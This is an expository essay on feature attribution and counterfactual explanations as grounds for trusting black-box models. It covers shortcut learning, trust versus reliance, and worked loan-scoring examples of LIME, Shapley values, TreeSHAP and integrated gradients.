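# Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations as grounds for trusting black-box models

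## Trust in a black-box model and why people ask for explanations

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation are two families of methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution gives each input feature, such as a word in a text or a figure on a loan form, a number estimating its contribution to one prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that leads the model to a different output, such as a rejected loan application with the income raised just enough for the model to approve it. Both are local, meaning that they explain one prediction rather than the model's behaviour as a whole. They are also post-hoc, meaning that they are computed after training, without changing the model.

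People mostly want such explanations for black-box models, whose users see inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. One cause is size. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note that a modern model can have millions of interconnected internal variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson. Owners also deliberately withhold how their models work, to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, or to stop applicants from gaming the system, so even a one-line formula can be a black box to the people it scores.

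Someone has to decide whether to act on a black-box model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a single prediction from trusting the model. A doctor with a computer-generated diagnosis has to decide whether to trust it enough to treat the patient. A hospital considering buying the system has to decide whether to trust the model to behave reasonably across all future patients.

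### Why good test accuracy is not enough

The standard evidence for a model is its accuracy on held-out data. Developers set aside some of their labelled examples, train the model on the rest, and then count how often it is right on the examples they set aside. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training data, but not a flaw that runs through the whole collection. If the training data contain a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label there but has no valid connection with it), the test data usually contain it too, so the shortcut works just as well on the test.

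Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. It got 94.0% of the test messages right. One of the words it used was "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then removed many of these features by hand and trained a second version. It did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on new data.

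Better models have not removed the problem. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular dataset for detecting fake news. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. All 21,417 genuine articles came from one news agency, and the 23,481 fake ones came from other outlets. A classifier given only each article's subject label scored 1.000, because the genuine and fake articles shared no subject labels.

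Verma's diagnosis is easy to state formally. Write each article as a pair (s, c), where c is the content that bears on whether the article is true and s is the publisher's house style, and let y be the label, real or fake. In the dataset, s carries far more information about y than it does in the world at large:

I(s; y) in the dataset ≫ I(s; y) in deployment,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Training rewards correct labels and nothing else, so if s is easier to extract than c, the model will learn s. A larger model does not help. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, and it scored higher than the simple classifiers within the dataset but lost more than twice as much when the topics changed. When Verma moved the trained models to LIAR, an independent collection of fact-checked claims, their ability to rank false claims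 above true ones was close to chance (0.54 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). LIAR consists of short claims rather than whole articles, so some of that drop may come from the change of format. It is hard to believe that all of it does.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the same approach as several publications of the time. The positive images came from scientific papers and various websites, while the negative images came from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any systematic difference between the two sources to predict disease. They did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

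Testing at other hospitals is a good remedy, but it can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both collections. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network can raise its score by detecting sex, and the outside test will overstate its diagnostic skill.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) lists the conditions that a test score assumes: the data accurately represent the process they come from, that process does not shift much over time, and the metric measures what the user cares about. The last condition fails more often than one might expect. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports a test in which six leading models answered multiple-choice questions about medical images, first with the images and then without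 them. Scores on questions from the medical journal JAMA held relatively steady when the images were removed, so a high score on those questions is weak evidence that a model can read an image.

Test scores are still useful. Verma and DeGrave and colleagues exposed the shortcuts largely through further tests on better-chosen data. But a user often has no such data and cannot tell from the reported score whether the model achieved it by using a shortcut. Explanations are supposed to provide that information.

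### Trust, warranted trust and reliance

People use "trust" to mean different things, which causes a good deal of confusion. Following Lee and See, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is the confidence in a system that people report on a questionnaire, while reliance is what they do with its advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Experiments find only a moderate link between trust and reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the system's recommendation, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A study that measures only trust ratings therefore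 does not show whether people would rely on the system.

People can rely on a model too much as well as too little. Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every recommendation of a very accurate model will get good results on average, even without this ability.

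Jacovi and Miller's account of justified trust starts from risk, because where nothing bad can happen to the user, there is nothing to trust. In their example of credit scoring, the loan officer risks a default, and the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve. They add that people always trust a model *to do something*, such as predict correctly or not discriminate by race, and they call this a contract. A person H trusts a model M with respect to a contract C if H believes that M can keep C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does. M is trustworthy with respect to C if it can in fact keep C.

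Trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. We can test this by imagining that the model became worse at keeping the contract and asking whether the user's trust would fall. Suppose a loan officer trusts a scoring system because its screens look professional. The officer would trust it just as much if a coin toss replaced the model, so the trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The distinction matters a lot if the model later gets worse, because the officer would still trust it.

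Jacovi and Miller base an experiment on the definition. Researchers measure people's trust in a model, secretly damage or improve the model, and then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Distrust is likewise warranted when the model's failings cause it, so an explanation succeeds if it leads people to reject a bad model.

An explanation can also help when a model's overall accuracy is poor. Jacovi and Miller imagine a classifier that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation shows that the classifier is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another, a user has good reason to trust it on the first group, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

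### The argument from explanation to trust

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the basic idea with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor knows which symptoms go with flu and can accept or reject the prediction on that basis. Jacovi and Miller call the resulting trust intrinsic. They say it requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning process and that this process match the user's prior idea of good reasoning.

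Spelled out, the argument has four steps, and each makes its own assumption.

1. The method describes the model. This assumes faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is accurate about what the model computes. To support trust in later predictions it must also be informative, and narrow down how the model can behave on other inputs.
2. The user understands the description. This assumes that people draw the right conclusions from it, which is more than feeling that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding written explanations to visual ones raised people's ratings of their own understanding, and the people whose ratings rose more also reported a larger increase in trust. Both measures are self-reports, so the result is compatible with everyone having misunderstood.
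3. The user compares the description with domain knowledge, that is, with what he or she knows about the subject independently of the model. This assumes that the user has such knowledge, that it is correct, and that a good model would agree with it. Jacovi and Miller point out that a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for an expert task and still have no idea whether it is a sensible tree.
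4. The user trusts or distrusts the model accordingly. This assumes that people respond to what the explanation contains, and not simply to the fact that there is one.

The assumption about domain knowledge is delicate because a mismatch has two possible causes. The model may be using a shortcut, or it may have found something real that experts don't know about. Dartmouth Health, the American hospital system, describes a study of knee X-rays that illustrates both possibilities. AI models can detect patterns in X-rays that humans cannot see, but the models in this study also seemed to tell from patients' knees whether they drank beer. Common sense is enough to dismiss the beer result, but it would not be enough to judge a subtle pattern in the bone.

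If any step fails, the user's verdict no longer reliably reflects the model's quality, but the user may not trust the model any less. Suppose a model relies on the hospital's name, but the explanation method produces a plausible list of symptoms. The doctor will understand the list, see that it agrees with the textbook, and trust the model more. This is the worst case, and the doctor would not notice anything wrong.

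Researchers disagree about how much of this argument holds. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, reports that many studies assume that explanations increase trust, an assumption that Kästner and colleagues named the explainability-trust hypothesis in 2021. The survey objects that this neglects how explanations can also show people when *not* to trust a model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the idea that explanations can calibrate trust among the field's false assumptions, citing evidence that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions whether trust must follow explanation, since people may need trust precisely where explanation is too difficult. These objections mostly concern what users do with an explanation, which is a separate question from whether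 the explanation is accurate, a partly mathematical matter.

### Where the two families came from

Feature attribution is older than the current debate, but Ribeiro and colleagues tied it to trust in their 2016 paper, "Why Should I Trust You?" Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a simple model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of one input, without needing access to its internals. They wanted to help people decide whether to use a model. A year later, Wachter and colleagues approached the problem from European data protection law and from the perspective of the person affected by a decision. They argued that this person does not need to know the model's internal logic, and proposed counterfactual explanations, such as that the bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They suggested that such an explanation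 could help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They were also concerned with trust, which they considered essential if society is to accept automated decisions.

### A loan model

A small invented example makes it possible to check what each method gets right. A bank scores loan applications with the formula

f = 3x + xs,

where x is annual income in units of $10,000 and s is savings in units of $1,000. It grants a loan if the score is at least 30. One applicant has been refused. The reference person, whose application the bank approved, will serve for comparison.

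| | Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | $40,000 (x = 4) | $1,000 (s = 1) | 3·4 + 4·1 = 16 | Refused |
| Reference person | $60,000 (x = 6) | $5,000 (s = 5) | 3·6 + 6·5 = 48 | Approved |

Because of the product xs, the value of savings depends on income. Another $1,000 in the bank adds 4 points to the applicant's score and 6 to the reference person's. A loan officer would be glad to see that both income and savings raise the score, but might be concerned to learn that a retired person with no income and a million dollars in savings scores zero.

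The reader can work this out from the formula, but the applicant knows only the two figures on the form, the score of 16, and the refusal.

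## Attribution by perturbing the input: LIME and Shapley values

Anyone who can submit applications to the bank's scoring system can learn something about its formula without seeing it, by altering an application, recording the new score, and repeating. LIME and Shapley values both turn such experiments into one number per feature. Because they use only the model's inputs and outputs, the same code works for a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a formula in a spreadsheet.

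It is hard to decide what should replace a feature's actual value and how to combine the results when one feature's effect depends on another. Different decisions give different attributions for the same prediction, so users need to know how an attribution was computed to compare it with domain knowledge.

### LIME step by step

LIME first translates the input into simplified features that a person can recognise, though the model itself may use far less readable ones. Ribeiro and colleagues use the presence or absence of each word for text, and of each superpixel (a contiguous patch of similar pixels) for images. The simplified input is a row of ones, and changing a one to a zero means deleting a word or greying out a patch.

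The program then makes several thousand altered copies of the input. For each copy it picks at random how many features to keep and which ones, and it runs the black-box model on the result. Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each copy z gets a weight that depends on its distance D from the original input x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The number σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

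Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the black box's outputs on these copies. Writing z′ for the simplified version of z, the objective is to find the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum measures how badly g reproduces the black box f near the original input, and Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity if g uses more than K features and to zero otherwise, so that an explanation doesn't list hundreds of words. Solving this optimisation problem exactly is intractable, so they choose the K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit their coefficients by least squares.

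The coefficients of g are the attributions. If "Posting" has a large positive coefficient for atheism, the classifier tended to assign a higher probability of atheism to copies close to the original that contained the word than to those that didn't. For the newsgroup classifier described earlier, one such list contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re". People with no training in statistics can see that these words come from message headers, not from arguments about God. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people could use such lists to choose between classifiers.

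The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, not on the size of the training data. Explaining one prediction using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016 for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for Inception, an image network.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limitations. First, simplified features cannot express every reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will reveal why, because the tone is in all of them. Second, if the model is strongly curved even close to the input, no linear model will describe it well there. Users can detect the second problem because the program can report how well g fits the altered copies.

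### LIME on tables of numbers

An income cannot be present or absent, so LIME needs another kind of simplified feature for a loan form. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the public software's default method, which divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. The simplified feature is 1 if a copy's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's and 0 if it doesn't. A user then reads that "income between $35,000 and $52,000" counted against the applicant, which is easier to understand than a coefficient on income.

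Some of what they proved is reassuring. With enough perturbed copies, the coefficients converge to values given by an explicit formula. Features the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is linear, each attribution is the model's coefficient for that feature multiplied by a factor that depends only on the bins.

Binning also gives two applicants the same explanation if they fall in the same bins on every feature, even if the model scores them differently. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations. The factor can also be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model with ten features and an input in the middle of every feature's range. When they changed the number of bins from four to five and kept the model the same, all ten attributions fell to nearly zero. With five bins, the input falls in the middle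 one, whose average is about the same as the average of the other four, so the difference between them is close to zero.

### Kernel width

The loan example shows what the kernel width does. Suppose that switching a feature off means replacing the applicant's value with the reference person's. There are then only four possible copies:

| | Applicant's savings | Reference person's savings |
|---|---|---|
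| Applicant's income | 16 | 32 |
| Reference person's income | 24 | 48 |

Give the applicant's own form weight 1, the two copies with one replacement weight w, and the copy with both replacements weight w². Without a penalty term, the least-squares coefficients are

income: −(8 + 16w) / (1 + w)
savings: −(16 + 24w) / (1 + w).

The attributions are −8 and −16 with a very narrow kernel, where w is close to 0, and −12 and −20 with a very wide one, where w is close to 1. They differ because of the product in the bank's formula. Replacing the reference person's income with the applicant's lowers the score by 8 points at the applicant's level of savings and by 16 points at the reference person's, and the kernel width determines how these two effects are mixed.

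Income and savings keep their signs and their order in this case, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that signs can change too. When they explained a model trained on wine data, one feature's attribution switched between positive and negative as they varied the width. Someone checking that explanation against what they know about wine could approve or reject the model depending on the width setting.

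Very narrow kernels can also shrink attributions to zero. The software adds a small penalty for large coefficients, and this penalty dominates the fit when the altered copies carry almost no weight. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, got attributions of zero for every feature on wine data at a width of 0.1. Wider kernels give more stable attributions, but *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that the linear model then fits the black box less closely. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that no criterion for choosing a width is widely accepted.

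### Random sampling

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. Later experiments contradict this, and *Green LIME* (2025) names instability between runs as the most common criticism of the method.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest to classify breast tumours and explained the same prediction 100 times, using 1,000 new perturbed copies of the input and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. The explanations were much less consistent for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 features, made up of 25 measurements at each of 24 time points. They compared the top-five lists from repeated runs by dividing the number of features that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that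 share only two features score 0.25, so a doctor who ran the explanation twice would typically have seen mostly different features.

Drawing more copies reduces this instability. Before selecting each feature, Zhou and colleagues' method checks whether its lead over the runner-up is larger than chance would produce, and draws more copies if it is not. With up to 100,000 copies, the overlap rose to 1.0 for the first patient and 0.78 for the second. They warn, however, that a linear model with a few features may describe such a network poorly. A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, since fixing the random seed would also make it stable.

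### Shapley values: averaging over orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. To explain a prediction, the method treats the features as the participants and divides among them the difference between the model's output for the input in question and its output for a reference input.

Start with the reference person's form, which scores 48, and replace the entries with the applicant's one at a time until the score is 16. Each feature gets the change that occurs when its turn comes. The trouble is that the order matters:

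| Order of replacement | Change due to income | Change due to savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 48 → 32: −16 | 32 → 16: −16 | −32 |
| Savings, then income | 24 → 16: −8 | 48 → 24: −24 | −32 |
| Average | −12 | −20 | −32 |

Neither order is more natural than the other, so Shapley's solution is to average over all of them. Income receives −12 and savings −20.

For d features, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, minus the output for the reference input. The function v is the value function. When feature i's turn comes after exactly the features in S, its contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). There are |S|! ways to order the features before it and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to order those after it, out of d! orders in total. The average over all orders is therefore

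φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i.

What makes this more than one reasonable average among many is a theorem. Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference, here −32.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same contribution to every set receive the same amount.
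- Dummy: a feature that never changes v receives zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the loan example illustrates it. Replacing income alone changes the score by −16, and replacing savings alone changes it by −24. Replacing both changes it by −32 rather than the sum of −40, so there is a joint effect of +8 that appears only when both are replaced. Any value function can be split into effects like these, each of which appears only when a particular set of features is complete. For each effect, the dummy axiom means that features outside the set get nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among those inside. By linearity, each feature's attribution is the sum of its shares. Income therefore gets −16 + 4 = −12, and savings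 gets −24 + 4 = −20.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier attribution methods under this theory and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_d z′_d,

a starting value plus one contribution for each feature that is present. This is what "additive" means. They then showed that only Shapley values have three properties together. The contributions add up to the model's output. A missing feature gets zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual kernel does not guarantee all three.

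The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the differences once someone has chosen the value function, but not which function to choose. It therefore doesn't show that SHAP is the correct explanation of a model, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

### What Shapley values cost

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. That is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features, beyond which people estimate the values.

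The simplest estimate averages over randomly chosen orders. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, is LIME with a different kernel. Drop the penalty Ω and give each copy that keeps k of the d features the weight

π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. Fitted to all the subsets, the coefficients are then exactly the Shapley values. LIME's weights shrink steadily as a copy moves away from the input, but these are highest for copies that keep almost all features *or* almost none. With ten features, a copy that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. For k = 0 and k = d the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the reference output and the actual output exactly.

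In the loan example, the fit must start at 48 and end at 16, so the two attributions must sum to −32. Replacing income alone gives −16 and replacing savings alone gives −24, a total of −40. Least squares splits the excess of 8 evenly between them, which again gives −12 and −20.

In practice KernelSHAP fits a sample of the subsets, so its results vary between runs much as LIME's do. It also runs the model once for every pairing of a subset with a reference input. With 2,000 subsets and 100 reference inputs, one explanation takes 200,000 predictions.

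Shapley values are much easier to compute when the type of model is known. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. For collections of decision trees, which are popular in credit scoring, Lundberg and colleagues later developed TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in time proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D their depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this takes roughly a million steps, whereas enumerating the subsets of 30 features would take about a billion runs of the whole model. TreeSHAP requires access to the model's internal structure, so an outsider who can only query the model cannot use it.

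### Three correct answers about one refusal

The applicant could receive any of these explanations:

| Method | Income | Savings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value against the approved person (x = 6, s = 5) | −12 | −20 | Why did the applicant score 32 points less than this approved person? |
| Linear fit very close to the applicant | 4 | 4 | How fast does the score rise if income or savings rises a little? |
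| Shapley value against a person with x = 5, s = 1 | −4 | 0 | Why did the applicant score 4 points less than someone with $50,000 and the same savings? |

The linear fit here is LIME without bins, run on copies that differ only slightly from the applicant's form. Near x = 4 and s = 1, the score rises by 3 + s = 4 points per unit of income and by x = 4 points per unit of savings. The two slopes are equal only because income is measured in tens of thousands of dollars and savings in thousands. An extra dollar of savings raises the score ten times as much as an extra dollar of income.

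In the last row, the reference person has the same savings as the applicant. Savings cannot explain a difference between them, so savings get an attribution of zero, although the model may still use savings.

All three rows describe the same formula accurately, but they would lead a loan officer to different verdicts. An officer who believes savings should hardly matter would object to the first row and be happy with the last. Someone who wanted the model to look good could choose a reference person who produces a favorable row.

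The numbers are also easy to misread. The −12 for income means that this applicant earns less than the reference person, not that income lowers the score. Earning as much as the reference person would add 8 points, not 12, if nothing else changed, and matching only the reference person's savings would add 16. The Shapley values are averages over orders, and no single change to the form produces them.

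Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement must come from methods that measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same reference input, value function and other settings. They are right, but this doesn't help a user who sees a bar chart labelled "importance" that lists none of those settings.

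### Filling in absent features: the marginal or the conditional distribution

A bank would usually compare an applicant with a large set of past applicants and average over them, rather than use a single reference person. The program must then choose which past applicants to draw values from. If income is present and savings are absent, it could fill in savings from all past applicants or only from those with the same income as the current applicant.

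Filling in from everyone uses the marginal distribution. Filling in from similar people uses the conditional distribution. Write x_S for the applicant's values on the features in S, and X for a random past applicant. Up to a constant, the two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal and conditional versions are equal if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, as income and savings are, the marginal version creates unrealistic applicants, such as someone with almost no income and a top earner's savings, and includes the model's scores for them in the explanation. The conditional version can in that case give credit to features that the model does not use.

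*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of the second problem. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the features share a credit of 1/2. Marginal filling-in gives all of it to x₁. With conditional filling-in, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so knowing either feature raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets the full 1/2, and on average each gets 1/4, even though the model never uses x₂.

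This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, and with conditional filling-in the value function depends on x₂ even though the model does not.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then used the marginal one as an approximation because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is correct and that efforts to improve on it are a mistake. They argue causally that the numbers entered into a program cause its output, however income and savings are related in the world. Finding the effect of one entry therefore means setting it by hand and leaving the distribution of the other entries unchanged, as marginal filling-in does. According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas and colleagues took the opposite position for uses in risk management, objecting that the marginal version tests the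 model at points that real data never reach, where strongly correlated features can get implausibly large attributions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. Marginal attributions are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional attributions are true to the data because they share credit among features that carry the same information. The paper supports each half of this argument with an experiment.

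For the model half, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them one after another to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But in a linear model, the marginal attribution is the change from setting a feature to its average, so this result was almost guaranteed and illustrates the definition more than it supports it.

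Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes that the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory, but not to someone deciding whether to trust the model, because the explanation includes genes that the model ignores.

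Most of the cases in the introduction are of the second kind. If a doctor wants to know whether a model uses the hospital's name, conditional attributions can credit the name when the model ignores it. If the model does use it, they can give part of the name's credit to plausible-looking symptoms that are common at that hospital, which makes the shortcut harder to spot. Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations of models, and that seems right.

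An exception that matters for fairness arises when, for example, a bank removes a sensitive feature but the model reconstructs it from correlated ones. Marginal attributions will give the removed feature zero, while conditional ones can reveal the dependence. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicted deaths in a health survey without using body mass index. Conditional attributions still gave the index credit because it was correlated with waist size and other features. The researchers concede that a plain analysis of correlations could also find such proxies.

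Neither version accounts for which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version that does, and it divides a feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that acts through other features. The user must supply the causal relations, which are often themselves disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats the choice of value function as controversial. TreeSHAP offers a setting for each of the first two versions, and the two settings give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

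### Interactions

One list of numbers, one per feature, has no place for the joint effect of +8 in the loan example. The Shapley value splits it down the middle, and afterwards nobody can tell that it was there. Consider a second bank that scores applications with

f = 6x + 5s − 13.

The second bank also gives the reference person 48 and the applicant 16, and its Shapley values for the applicant are also −12 and −20. A loan officer would see identical scores and explanations. But the retired person with no income and a million dollars in savings, who scores zero at the first bank, scores 4,987 at the second. The attributions are correct for both banks but don't show this difference between them.

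Reporting interactions separately fixes this. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index, introduced by Dhamdhere and colleagues, extends the Shapley value from single features to pairs or larger groups. With pairs included, the first bank's explanation becomes −16 for income, −24 for savings and +8 for the two together, which still adds up to −32. The positive sign means that low income and low savings overlap as reasons for a low score, so having little in savings lowers the score less for someone who also has little income. The second bank's numbers are −12, −20 and 0, so the two banks' explanations now differ.

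For neural networks and other models with smooth outputs, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee's Integrated Hessians extends integrated gradients by using second derivatives to measure interactions between features. Its values also add up to the whole difference between the output and the reference output.

Interactions take a lot of computation and are tiring to read. Twenty features have 190 pairs, and few doctors will go through 190 numbers. Interactions also depend on the reference input. If the reference is the person with $50,000 and the same savings as the applicant, the first bank's interaction is zero, because only one entry differs. To find out whether its model contained a product like xs, a bank would have to compare people who differ in both x and s.

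### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey's survey classifies attribution methods by five choices that a researcher makes, often without stating them: the value function, the reference input, the distribution of altered copies, and, for certain methods designed for neural networks, a path between two inputs and a rule for passing credit back through the network. Their central claim is that no attribution is free of such assumptions. They propose that anyone who publishes attributions report ten items, and show how a study of credit risk might do so:

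| Item to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted decision trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| Features, their grouping and display | 14 columns of the credit data |
| Reference inputs | 1,000 records from the training data |
| Value function or distribution of copies | Marginal |
| Path or sampling design | Exact TreeSHAP |
| Axioms that hold and fail | All four Shapley axioms hold |
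| Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling error |
| Sanity checks | Attributions change almost entirely when the model gets random parameters |
| A measure of faithfulness or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Attributions can be used to predict how much a model's output will change when the input is altered slightly. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes.

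The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard. It would help a researcher or auditor reproduce an attribution and see what it measures, but it would help the loan officer much less, since an officer with a queue of applicants is unlikely to look up the value function. Printing the comparison next to the numbers ("compared with an approved applicant who earns $60,000 and has $5,000 in savings") would probably help the officer more. None of the ten items covers interactions, so a bank with a formula like 3x + xs would benefit from adding them.

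## Attribution from gradients in neural networks

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a prediction by running the model on thousands of altered inputs. Someone with access to the neural network can work much faster, because the software that trains networks already computes derivatives. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the output with respect to every input, even for an image of 150,000 numbers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 attribution methods in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and found that a plain gradient map took 32 milliseconds per image, while LIME took 1.5 seconds. But like TreeSHAP, these methods require access to the model, so outsiders cannot use them.

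### What a gradient measures

The gradient lists, for each feature, how fast the output would rise if that feature increased slightly and the others stayed the same. For the loan applicant's form, the gradient is 4 for income and 4 for savings. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient to draw saliency maps of photographs, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect the score for a class.

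These maps tend to look like television static. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that this is because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, since training does not require them to be smooth. To reduce the static, they add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this many times and average the results. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that about 50 noisy copies usually give a readable map, but that it is uncertain whether the static comes from the model or from the attribution method. If it comes from the model, smoothing makes the model look more regular than it is.

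Gradients also vanish where the output saturates, or levels off. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on time in their current job, and this score rises steadily to one point over the first year and then stays there. An applicant with two years in the job has the full point, but another week would add nothing, so the gradient is zero. A loan officer could conclude that the model doesn't use employment history, even though that history earned the applicant a point.

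### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve the saturation problem by averaging the gradient over a whole path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a reference input r to the actual input a. For an image with a black reference, this means fading the picture in from black. Feature i receives

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + t(a − r) ) dt,

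where t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average derivative along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. In the job example, with a reference of zero years, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2 years, and the attribution is 1, the full point.

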